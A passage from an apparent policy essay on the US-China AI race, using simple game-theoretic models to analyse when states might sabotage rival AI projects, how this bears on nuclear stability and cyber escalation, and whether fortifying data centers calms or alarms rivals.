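These results depend heavily on what each state expects the other to do. Tan gives the nuclear power a rival that will stay quiet and the AI power a rival that will not. To see how much this matters, let q be the chance that the rival deploys if a state waits. Waiting then has an expected loss of q(1 − π)D, and the threshold becomes

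(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π.

With even odds and D at 100, Tan's threshold is 2 when the rival is certain (q = 1). It rises to 12 at 90 percent, 52 at 50 percent, and 102 at zero, the same as in the nuclear case. Most of the contrast between nuclear weapons and AI therefore comes from the assumption that the AI race cannot stop. Tan defends this assumption by saying his model describes a race already under way. RAND researchers modeled an earlier stage, when states were still choosing whether to race, and found that restraint could be stable if the danger from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of being first.

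Katzke and Futerman are also more hopeful. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0, so a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. The low payoff for winning reflects their view that the winner might lose control of its AI or of its own democracy. But they also describe a case in which an American government would race even if it saw only a 20 percent chance that China would build the system if America waited. It would accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system if it considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction.

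The assumption that the winner takes everything also matters. If the loser keeps a share S of the prize, the threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π), so a share of a quarter raises it only from 2 to 4. To eliminate the suicide region in this example, the loser would need about 49.5 percent, nearly an equal split. Few governments would promise that to a rival, but it might come about without a promise. Delaney, writing for the IAPS, argues that the size of the gap matters more than who arrives first, and that China would probably keep its power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's.

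Tan does not include sabotage, but adding it gives Hendrycks and Khoja an argument they have not made. If a state could stop 80 percent of its rival's attempts to deploy, q would fall from 1 to 0.2 and the threshold would rise from 2 to 82. A state confident that it could stop its rival would have much less need to rush. But the calculation assumes that sabotage has no downside for the state that uses it, and a serious chance of war would take away much of the benefit.

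Tan argues that better information would help only for part of the race. As long as inspections show that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can take its time. Once they show that the rival is close, the state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system in self-defense. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a binding agreement to share the prize.

### Pressure on nuclear forces

An AI project could also revive use-or-lose pressure on nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentives for a first strike by giving priority to weapons that could survive one. A successful AI project might increase those incentives again. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose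 its ability to retaliate would have a reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or cyberattacks to try to keep the war limited.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might threaten nuclear forces. It could help an enemy locate missiles, warheads and submarines, and swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command systems very quickly. As governments became less sure that their weapons would survive, they would move toward hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. AI that sped up military decisions would leave governments less time to catch mistakes.

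James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could make a "splendid first strike" possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker could not test such a complicated operation in advance. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect command systems from outside networks and keep several ways of delivering warheads. In 1976, Steinbruner and Garwin made a similar point about testing.

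Submarines show why Fearon is probably right about the attacker. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and AI gives its enemy a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is only 35 percent, and a single survivor could destroy dozens of cities. Even at 99 percent per submarine, the attacker has almost a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and few leaders would start a nuclear war on those odds.

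The country that owns the submarines would still be alarmed by a 35 percent chance of losing its entire force at sea, and its leaders could not be sure that the enemy would be as cautious as Fearon expects. Those leaders might spread launch authority more widely or prepare to fire their land-based missiles on warning, long before a disarming strike became a sensible gamble. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what it can actually do, and Brundage warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first."

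That fear would also change how the victim interpreted a maiming attack. In the earlier example, the president could take weeks to investigate sabotage because her means of retaliation were safe. If she believed that China's AI was close to finding her submarines, she might see the loss of an American data center as the start of an attack on her nuclear forces and no longer think she had weeks to investigate.

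## Perceived closing windows in the AI race

A president who thinks a rival's AI has almost located her submarines fears that an attack could come soon. Even a government that expects no attack may fear that a rival will gain a permanent lead in AI. If it thinks it could stop the rival this year but not next year, it has the same preventive motive that a temporary lead in missiles supposedly gave the Soviet Union around 1980.

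### When sabotage pays

Let q be the probability that the rival overtakes the government for good, and put the loss from that at 100. Sabotage costs R, which covers retaliation, diplomatic damage and the risk of war, and it has a probability e of stopping the rival. A government that waits expects to lose 100q. If it turns to sabotage, it pays R for certain and may still fall behind, so it expects to lose R + (1 − e) × 100q. Sabotage looks like the better choice when

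q > R / (100e).

With R at 30 and an even chance of success, sabotage is worthwhile only if the government thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to overtake it. If the chance of success is 90 percent, the threshold falls to 33 percent. With R at 60 and an even chance of success, the threshold is 120 percent, so sabotage is not worthwhile even for a government that is certain of losing the race.

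The probability q is the chance that the rival will get far ahead multiplied by the chance that it would then use its lead to do serious harm. If a government puts the first at 80 percent and the second at 90 percent, q is 72 percent, above the 60 percent threshold. If the rival's assurances lower the second estimate to 70 percent, q falls to 56 percent and the government holds back, although it still thinks serious harm is more likely than not.

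*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) relies on this effect. It considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI against them, and suggests that a modest gain in their confidence might be enough to avert a preventive war. An assurance does not have to remove all fear, so Hendrycks and Khoja's doubts about American promises are a weaker objection than they seem.

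### What would make an attack likely

The fullest study of this motive is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It examines how rapid progress toward AGI would affect relations between states and leaves the technical forecasts to others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the published version at length in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He reports that the framework has four variables, each of which fits into the condition above.

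| Variable in the RAND framework | Place in the condition | What would make an attack on an AI project more tempting |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | q and the loss of 100 | AGI brings explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, quickly and for good |
| How well prevention works | e | Progress depends on a few vulnerable data centers |
| What prevention costs | R | Leaders think they can use force without starting a general war |
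| Whether conflict seems inevitable | q | Leaders expect the rival to attack them, or to make extreme demands, once it is stronger |

According to the RAND study, the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

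Even so, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. One reason to agree is that a leader would have to hold four beliefs at once, about growth, military advantage, speed and permanence. If he had an even chance of holding each, and they were independent, he would hold all four only about 6 percent of the time. But the beliefs are unlikely to be independent. Clark writes that the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled," meaning convinced that the technology will transform everything. A leader who is convinced of that usually accepts all four beliefs, so if half of all leaders were, the share holding all four would be closer to 50 percent than to 6. Those leaders would still have to believe that force would work and that they could bear the consequences.

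The abstract of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reports that states seem more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The debate over MAIM has mostly missed this finding. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly describe a country that is behind and sabotages the leader, while the RAND finding suggests more concern about a leader that attacks the country behind it.

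The condition shows how this could happen. A country without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent, perhaps with R at 60 and an even chance of success, so sabotage would never be worthwhile. A country that already had AGI might use it to plan a better attack and to defend itself afterward. With R at 30 and a 90 percent chance of success, it would attack if q were above 33 percent. Losing a monopoly would do less harm than falling permanently behind. If the loss is 50 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 67 percent, but a nervous government could still estimate q to be above that. Kennedy was in a similar position when he considered attacking China's nuclear program, but China had no nuclear weapons then. Now that China has them, R remains high for an American leader.

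### Fearon's limit on the loss

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that falling behind would be a catastrophe. James Fearon disputes this in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution." He doubts that AGI could make possible either a disarming first strike or a perfect defense against nuclear attack. Even a country with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AGI therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

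If Fearon is right, the country that loses the race becomes poorer and weaker than its rival but keeps its independence. Suppose its loss is then 40 instead of 100. With R at 30, sabotage with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if q is above 83 percent, and sabotage with a 50 percent chance is never worthwhile. Fearon thinks the main danger is that AGI could help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical and radiological weapons or run campaigns that undermine a society from within. Bombing a rival government's data center would be a poor defense against either.

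His argument would calm a leader who accepted it. But leaders base their calculation on the loss they expect, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

RAND has begun to study these beliefs with a game called Breakwater, introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published on April 29. The game is meant to explore when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes the results from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. That caution is warranted, because a few rounds can suggest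 which beliefs lead players to attack but can't show how often real governments would.

In an earlier set of RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants had to advise the US government after the arrival of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, and they disagreed about that partly because they meant different things by AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures might have exposed a mistake about how urgent the situation was.

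### A sudden leap or gradual progress

A closing window requires a disappearing opportunity to act as well as high stakes. A government that can act later usually gains by waiting to learn more, even when the stakes are high.

A government that puts q at 70 percent, with R at 30 and an even chance that sabotage will work, expects to lose 65 if it attacks now and 70 if it never attacks. If it could wait a year, learn for certain whether the rival will overtake it, and then attack with the same chance of success, it would attack only in the 70 percent of cases where it had to. Its expected loss would then be 56, so waiting would be the best choice. But if the rival will have protected its project by then and cut the chance of success to 20 percent, a late attack is not worth making. The expected loss from waiting goes back up to 70, so the government attacks now. In this example, it waits as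 long as next year's attack would have a better than 37 percent chance of working.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe a world where that chance drops quickly. They regard most military gaps between countries as harmful but bearable, but think an intelligence recursion could create an unbearable one within months. The country behind would have to act before the recursion finished or lose the ability to act.

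Mazarr expects no such moment. He argues that progress will be gradual and uneven, and thinks it will come from many directions at once. Developers will probably need new training methods to reach superintelligence, and computing power will depend on how they link chips together as well as on the quality of each chip. He also thinks that biology and strategic decision-making involve too many interacting causes for a very intelligent AI to master them all at once. A country could then be ahead in one field and behind in another. A government that missed one chance to act would have others, so it would not have to act right away.

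Mazarr's argument is weaker where it concerns leaders. He accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but expects gradual progress to be "apparent enough to leaders on all sides" to calm them. Yet gradual progress can look sudden to rivals if, for example, a company keeps its results secret for a year and then releases them together.

The evidence on AI-automated research so far supports a feedback loop but gives little indication of its speed. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI. But if coding takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole team works only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Hendrycks and Khoja's leap requires AI systems to take over nearly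 all of the research, including the choice of experiments. Chinese developers can use coding agents too, and if they benefit equally, the gap need not grow.

Expert opinion is compatible with both views. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose estimates gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Many now expect AGI much sooner than 2047. Even a tenfold acceleration over five years would leave a rival far more time to respond than a recursion lasting a few months.

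The gap between the United States and China is hard to state as a single number because the two countries have somewhat different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Mazarr cites a Chinese view that open-source models, though less powerful, could win lasting influence over the AI that the rest of the world uses. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, its leaders probably put q well below any of the thresholds above.

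That could change abruptly. The IAPS analysis of deterrence notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can develop into superintelligence. It warns that if they keep that view and are wrong, China may be left working on other designs. The Chinese government would then discover late that it was losing a race it had not fully entered, and q might rise from 10 percent to 70 percent within weeks. China would have more time to respond if the technology then took months or years to mature.

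### Counting chips and guessing at algorithms

A government can estimate q only from what it can see of the rival's project. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers (August 2025) that MAIM's advocates concentrate on computing power, chips and data centers, which are relatively easy to observe. Progress may depend just as much on better algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data, which do not show up in satellite photographs.

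His main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek spent much less than American companies had on comparable models and used far less infrastructure. It credited part of its success to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model surprised them, which suggests that American intelligence had given them little warning.

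The problem resembles the one that misled American analysts in the 1970s, who could count Soviet silos but had to infer how accurate the missiles were. A country with a fifth of its rival's chips is far behind if both use them equally well. If its algorithms get ten times as much out of each chip, it has the equivalent of twice the rival's computing power. An analyst who counted every chip correctly still could not tell who was ahead without knowing how efficient each side's algorithms were. Analysts could at least observe Soviet missile tests, whereas a company can test a new algorithm with no sign visible from outside the building.

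Analysts can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is about to surge ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. He also imagines them missing a new architecture completely. American estimates of Soviet accuracy were too high, while the expectations that DeepSeek upset were too low, so these cases do not reliably show analysts which way to adjust their estimates.

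Leaders with different prior beliefs can correctly draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a stockpile of chips appears in 80 percent of cases in which a rival is about to overtake everyone, and in 30 percent of cases in which it is not. A government that initially put the chance of being overtaken at 10 percent should raise it to 23 percent after seeing the stockpile, and one that started at 30 percent should raise it to 53 percent. If sabotage carries a loss of 30 and works nine times in ten, only the second government's estimate exceeds the 33 percent threshold.

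Several things make a clearer view hard to get:

- **Dispersed work.** At least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, and several more are at work in allied European countries. Arnold thinks that China still has the easier job as an observer, because security at Western companies is lax and Chinese companies have close ties to their government. On the other hand, Chinese companies publish many of their models, which anyone can examine.
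- **Deception.** If a country makes its project look less advanced than it is and the rival finds out, the rival will trust even accurate reports less.
- **Spying that looks like theft.** An agent who learns enough to judge how far a project has advanced may also have learned enough to copy it. The country under observation has no way of knowing which he intended.

Inspections would have a similar drawback. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so intermixed, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Nuclear programs are easier to inspect because they use distinctive equipment with few other purposes. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies adopt standards that make military AI visibly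 different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware. That might help with weapons, but a recursion could run on ordinary commercial chips.

Arnold fears that uncertainty will cause a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once superintelligence seems close, and so tries to attack first. He overstates this risk for most threats to AI projects, because the rival's missiles and cyber units would survive such an attack. The preventive part of his argument is stronger. A government that thinks a breakthrough could happen faster than its spies could report it cannot count on learning more before it has to choose, so it gains much less by waiting.

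Poor information could also lead two governments to look at the same balance and each conclude that it would win a confrontation. AI "escapes easy counting," as Rendall and colleagues put it, and measurements of what models can do are often unreliable. One government might also have already suffered a cyberattack without noticing it.

### Who gains from announcing a window

Outsiders can check so little that leaders depend heavily on people who claim to know how close the race is. Many of those people have something to gain. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues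 quote all three as signs that the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. If the public accepts that idea, AI companies can expect lighter regulation and government agencies can expect larger budgets, much as the idea of a window of vulnerability helped the Air Force argue for the MX missile.

The claim may still be true. The silos were becoming more vulnerable in the late 1970s, even though the people who said so wanted new missiles. But a government should give more weight to claims that run against the speaker's interest, or that outsiders can test.

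In the missile debate, Nitze and his allies told Americans that their country was falling behind, which was an argument for spending more. That claim gave the Soviet Union no new reason to fear an attack, except through the weapons the spending might buy. By contrast, American leaders now often say that the winner of the AI race will take everything and that the United States is winning. President Trump has made both claims, according to Rendall and colleagues, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America leads China and everyone else. A Chinese official who believed these claims would have to raise both his estimate of q and his estimate of the loss, even though they may sound like confidence to a voter. Beijing gets the same message when a company tells investors it will soon automate its own research.

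Clark describes the resulting dilemma for people who work on AI policy. If they persuade leaders that AI will be immensely powerful, those leaders may be more willing to attack a rival's project. If they keep quiet, leaders may be unprepared when powerful AI arrives. Clark's company benefits when governments take AI seriously, so his warning about the danger of persuading them deserves some weight.

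Silence would probably be the worse choice, because a government that learns everything in one alarming briefing may conclude that only sabotage can work in time. If a government instead raises its estimate of q over several years, it has time to ask for assurances, invest in its own AI or negotiate.

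## Whether limited sabotage can work as a bargaining signal

A government that thinks it cannot wait any longer may still want to stop its rival without starting a war. MAIM's advocates hope it could begin with mild sabotage, give the rival a chance to back down, and escalate only if the rival pressed on. American planners hoped limited nuclear options would work similarly, provided that Soviet leaders understood a small strike as a message. Sabotage is a safer way to send a message because most of it would kill far fewer people than a nuclear strike, but the rival could miss it.

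### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a five-step ladder. It says little about what a rival should conclude from each step, so the last column of the table below gives the most natural reading.

| Step | What the attacker does | What the rival could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Collects information about the project | If it notices, that someone is watching |
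| Covert sabotage | Secretly slows or spoils the work, or steals the model weights | Nothing, unless it discovers the sabotage |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centers or the power plants that supply them | That someone objects strongly enough to act in the open |
| Strikes on data centers | Uses physical force against the same kinds of sites | That the attacker will risk a war to stop the project |
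| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers, or threatens things unrelated to AI | That continuing will cost the country more than the project |

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they can avoid them.

An escalation ladder can limit a conflict only if both sides recognize the boundaries between its steps. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, lists several things that strengthen a boundary, including agreed definitions, long precedent, costly public declarations and actions that everyone can see. Everyone can see when a conflict moves from cyberattacks to missile strikes, but the boundary between espionage and covert sabotage has almost none of these strengths because the attacker hides both. A government that finds an intruder in its networks may not know whether the intruder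 is there to spy or to sabotage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes the danger that the government will assume the worst and attack first. Even the mildest step could therefore provoke a response that the attacker never intended.

### What the rival would have to understand

A limited nuclear strike could work as a message only if the other side noticed it, knew who was responsible, saw that the attacker had held back, and knew what would stop further attacks. The first two conditions would usually have been met during the Cold War, because a nuclear explosion is obvious and few countries had nuclear weapons.

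An overt cyberattack would meet the first condition, and it would meet the second if the attacker admitted responsibility. The third is harder to meet, because a cyberattack relies on a hidden way into the rival's systems, and using it helps the rival find and close it. A country that has fired ten missiles, by contrast, visibly has hundreds left. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) describes cyber operations as having a "use it and lose it" quality and quotes the head of US Cyber Command as saying that the command's tools rarely last six months.

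Suppose an attacker has three ways into a rival's project and uses one as a warning. The rival then searches its networks, with an independent 50% chance of finding each of the other two. The attacker has a one in four chance of keeping both and a one in four chance of having none left to carry out its threat. It also can't prove that it has other ways in without revealing them. War on the Rocks summarizes the same argument from skeptics, who say that brandishing a cyber capability can undermine it.

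To meet the fourth condition, the attacker has to state a demand, because a rival whose data center loses power cannot tell from the outage whether the attacker objects to an intelligence recursion, to the project's size or to its nationality. The rival would also have to believe that complying would end the attacks.

The United States tried something like this in 2018, when it disabled the Internet Research Agency, a Russian online propaganda organization, on the day of the midterm elections. American officials also described an effort to hold Russian power plants at risk, which War on the Rocks presents as part of a campaign to warn Moscow against interfering. The demand was clear, and the effort against the power plants suggested that the United States could do more. A year later, the Washington Post reported that there was no evidence the operation had dissuaded Russia from further cyberattacks.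 This is only weak evidence of failure, because the immediate purpose was to protect one election. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex also had an obvious source and a stated reason, but Russia kept bombing Ukrainian data centers.

### Secret attacks and common knowledge

Covert sabotage appeals to Hendrycks and his co-authors partly because a rival may never recognize it. They note that training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, "providing cover to many cyberattacks," and expect some attacks to cause severe disruption with little diplomatic fallout. But they also write that each side's readiness to maim "must be common knowledge," so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. Common knowledge means that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

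The more ordinary a failure looks, the better it hides the attacker, but the less the victim learns from it. Suppose a certain kind of training failure happens in 20 percent of months for ordinary reasons. The victim's engineers think there is a 10 percent chance in any month that someone is sabotaging them, and that sabotage would always cause this failure. After one occurs, they should put the chance of sabotage at 36 percent. If the failure normally happened in only 2 percent of months, they should put it at 85 percent.

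Announcing a readiness to attack makes the engineers more likely to suspect sabotage from the start. If they initially put the probability of sabotage at 30 percent instead of 10, a failure of the common kind raises their estimate to 68 percent. This makes real sabotage easier to recognize, but an accident that caused the same kind of failure would also raise their estimate to 68 percent.

Secrecy and common knowledge are compatible up to a point, because a state can make its readiness to sabotage public while keeping each attack secret. Drivers slow down when they know the police use unmarked cars, even though they can't identify the cars. But a driver who is caught gets a ticket that names the offense, while a company whose training run fails gets no such explanation and may just start the run again.

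A government that never discovers the sabotage has no reason to raise its estimate of the risk, so Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that deterrence needs no attribution does not remove this difficulty. Attribution also matters for bargaining, because a government that wants the attacks to stop has to know whom to negotiate with.

They also argue that ambiguity can help, citing the American power grid. It may help to be ambiguous about where the limit lies, but not about the response. The response to an attack on the grid might be a nuclear strike, which nobody could mistake for an equipment fault.

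As they suggest, early escalation can show a rival what the attacker will not tolerate, but only if the rival can see it. This rules out covert sabotage unless the attacker later admits it. A few open attacks on similar projects might set a precedent that words could not. The ladder therefore becomes useful for bargaining only at its third step, where attacks become open and the risk of retaliation also rises.

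An attacker might avoid some of that risk by privately telling the rival's leaders what it had done and why, since they would face less public pressure to respond. But the attacker would have to give up the secret access it had used and trust the rival not to publish the confession.

A state could also decline to acknowledge an attack that everyone can trace to it, as Israel did for over a decade after its 2007 strike on Syria's reactor. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish this kind of denial from real uncertainty about who attacked. They ran survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy, varying whether an attack was deniable because the attacker had used cyber operations or a proxy group. Deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to favor escalation but led them to choose less intense responses. Sukin and Hedgecock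 attribute the first result to the victim's fear that letting a deniable attack pass will invite more of them. If governments react as the cadets did, deniable sabotage of an AI project would bring frequent but fairly mild retaliation. However, cadets do not carry a president's responsibilities, and an American sample is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond.

### Whether cyberattacks escalate less than bombing

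Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyberattacks rarely lead to escalation because they are poor tools for it. A state that wants to hit back may not have access to the right target in time, and even a successful attack usually does limited and temporary damage. Leaders also hesitate to sacrifice a source of intelligence, and see little reason to answer a cyberattack with bombs. Identifying the attacker takes time, which gives leaders a chance to calm down. Borghard and Lonergan offer these explanations as hypotheses to be tested, but they cite a survey of incidents between 2000 and 2014 in which rivals usually responded in kind and at about the same level.

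Experiments support the same conclusion. According to the Washington Post, a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 1,000 Americans and found that many were unwilling to retaliate by cyber means even when a cyberattack had done as much damage as an airstrike. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) summarizes the finding as lower public support for retaliation against cyber operations than against physical attacks with the same effects. This suggests that people respond to the means of attack as well as to the harm. In another experiment, described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52 percent of 800 respondents chose to de-escalate and 18 percent preferred escalatory cyber operations.

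The restraint was even more striking in six crisis war games that the Council on Foreign Relations describes in *What War Games Tell Us*. None of the defending teams retaliated for cyberattacks, even though they knew who had attacked them and some of the attacks were very large. One player explained that cyber was "different psychologically."

This makes it easier for a government to sabotage a rival without starting a war, but harder to make the rival take the sabotage seriously. In those games, the attacks did not provoke a response even though attribution was certain. Americans also seem to support cyberattacks more readily than other kinds of attack. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults to choose between military strikes that varied in weapon, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness. Respondents preferred cyberattacks to every other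 weapon, even when expected deaths and effectiveness were held constant. A president who orders a cyberattack is therefore choosing the option the public objects to least, which does little to show that she is willing to go further.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie 2026) provides the most direct test of cyber threats, using 394 plays of a war game called Tantalus with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, then received the other players' threats and could change course before acting. The game therefore recorded attacks that players planned but dropped because of a threat, which are normally impossible to observe. Threats of cyberattack changed players' plans less often than nuclear threats did. But players were as likely to abandon a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one, which suggests that a country could deter sabotage of its AI project by threatening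 to retaliate. Players seldom used threats to deter cyberattacks, apparently because they regarded the attacks as inevitable.

Almost all of this evidence concerns attacks that threatened much less than the loss of a race for superintelligence. Borghard and Lonergan allow that when the stakes are high, a state that wants to escalate but has no suitable cyberattack ready may use physical force instead. Jervis and Jason Healey, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), think that cyber operations relieve pressure in calm periods but can lead to war in an acute crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that two nuclear-armed equals have never used cyber operations against each other in such a crisis. If leaders come to believe, as MAIM's advocates do, that AI projects will decide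 whether states survive, past restraint over stolen data and brief power cuts will be a poor guide to their behavior.

Schneider identifies a related problem in American strategy. The United States wants other countries to treat its cyber operations as too minor to justify violence, but to treat a major cyberattack on Americans as grounds for severe punishment. MAIM's advocates need a rival to tolerate sabotage as a minor act while taking it seriously enough to comply with the demand behind it. The United States would have to respond the same way when its own projects were sabotaged.

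### From stopping a project to punishing a state

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting frontier AI development, applies this distinction to the escalation ladder. It treats every step before the last as denial, because the attacker is trying to make the project fail, and the last step as punishment, because the attacker threatens things the state values that are unrelated to AI.

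The victim may think the attacker crossed the boundary earlier. Power plants appear at both the third and fourth steps, and a plant that supplies a data center may also supply a city. The data center may also serve banks and hospitals. An attacker who meant only to stop a training run could therefore cause harm that looks like punishment. Hendrycks and his co-authors want new data centers built in remote places, partly so that attacks on them don't harm cities. Remote sites would also make the attacker's purpose easier to recognize.

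MIRI doubts that denial alone would be enough. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference early and return to a saved version from before it began. Chips are spread over many sites and differ from one another, which makes it hard to disable most of them at once. Even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. In the tabletop exercises MIRI draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players who expect sabotage to fail may produce that result in the game.

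If denial is weak, deterrence requires heavier punishment. In the earlier example, finishing the project was worth 100 and sabotage had an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If the attacker punishes the state whether or not the sabotage works, a punishment of more than 20 deters. If sabotage has only a 30 percent chance, the punishment must exceed 70. For a government that sees superintelligence as a matter of survival, only something close to a major war would be a loss that large, and the attacker would suffer in it too. A smaller punishment might deter a cautious government, because it dislikes gambling a huge investment on a project that could well fail. MIRI accepts that such caution helps MAIM, but warns that fear of losing the race could make leaders gamble more.

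States may also resort to punishment much earlier than the ladder implies. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of maiming gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because without inspections a state often cannot tell whether the rival has done anything that would justify an attack. A state could get around this by threatening assets that have no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but it would then be using the last step of the ladder to get information it needed at the start. MIRI would rather draw the line at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, long before anyone could start a recursion. A state could then say exactly what it objected to and check whether the rival had complied, but both countries would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

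## Whether protecting data centers calms or alarms a rival

An owner who expects sabotage can try to protect a data center by burying it, guarding it with interceptors or spreading its work over many sites. Nuclear strategists such as Schelling thought that protecting retaliatory forces made war less likely and that defending cities made it more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centers like cities. They want states to agree not to fortify data centers, and they cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses.

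### What the ABM Treaty left exposed

The ABM Treaty kept populations vulnerable by banning nationwide defenses against long-range missiles, but it let governments protect the forces they would use to retaliate. It allowed each country two defended sites, which the two governments cut to one in 1974, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States briefly defended a missile field in North Dakota. Both countries also went on hardening silos and building submarines, and the treaty did not limit defenses against bombers.

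An AI project does not clearly belong to either category. A city cannot attack anyone, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a successful project could help its owner find every missile submarine or shoot down a retaliatory strike. If they are right, the project is more like a missile shield than a city, and burying its data centers would stop rivals from interrupting its development.

Protection has the opposite effect if AI models are a country's means of retaliation. In the earlier example of models that carry out cyberattacks, an American president would strike first if she thought a Chinese attack was more than 25 percent likely, because striking would destroy most of the models that could hit back. Suppose China moves those models to protected sites. Her loss from striking first (L1) rises from 20 to 70, while her loss from being struck first (L2) stays at 80, so the threshold rises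 to 87.5 percent. By Schelling's reasoning about padlocks and warning systems, the United States should be glad that China has protected them.

If the Chinese project is a bid for dominance, protecting it could provoke an attack. In the earlier example of a closing window, a government attacked at once because its rival's project would be well protected a year later. The American government would learn from an excavation that such a deadline was approaching, so it may attack during construction even if the finished bunker would prevent an attack.

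### What outsiders can infer from a bunker

The right comparison depends on what the owner will do with the system, which a rival usually cannot see. A missile submarine has one purpose, but a data center can serve banks, run military software and train a more powerful model on the same chips. Two of the Yandex sites that Ukraine hit handled both ordinary cloud services and AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

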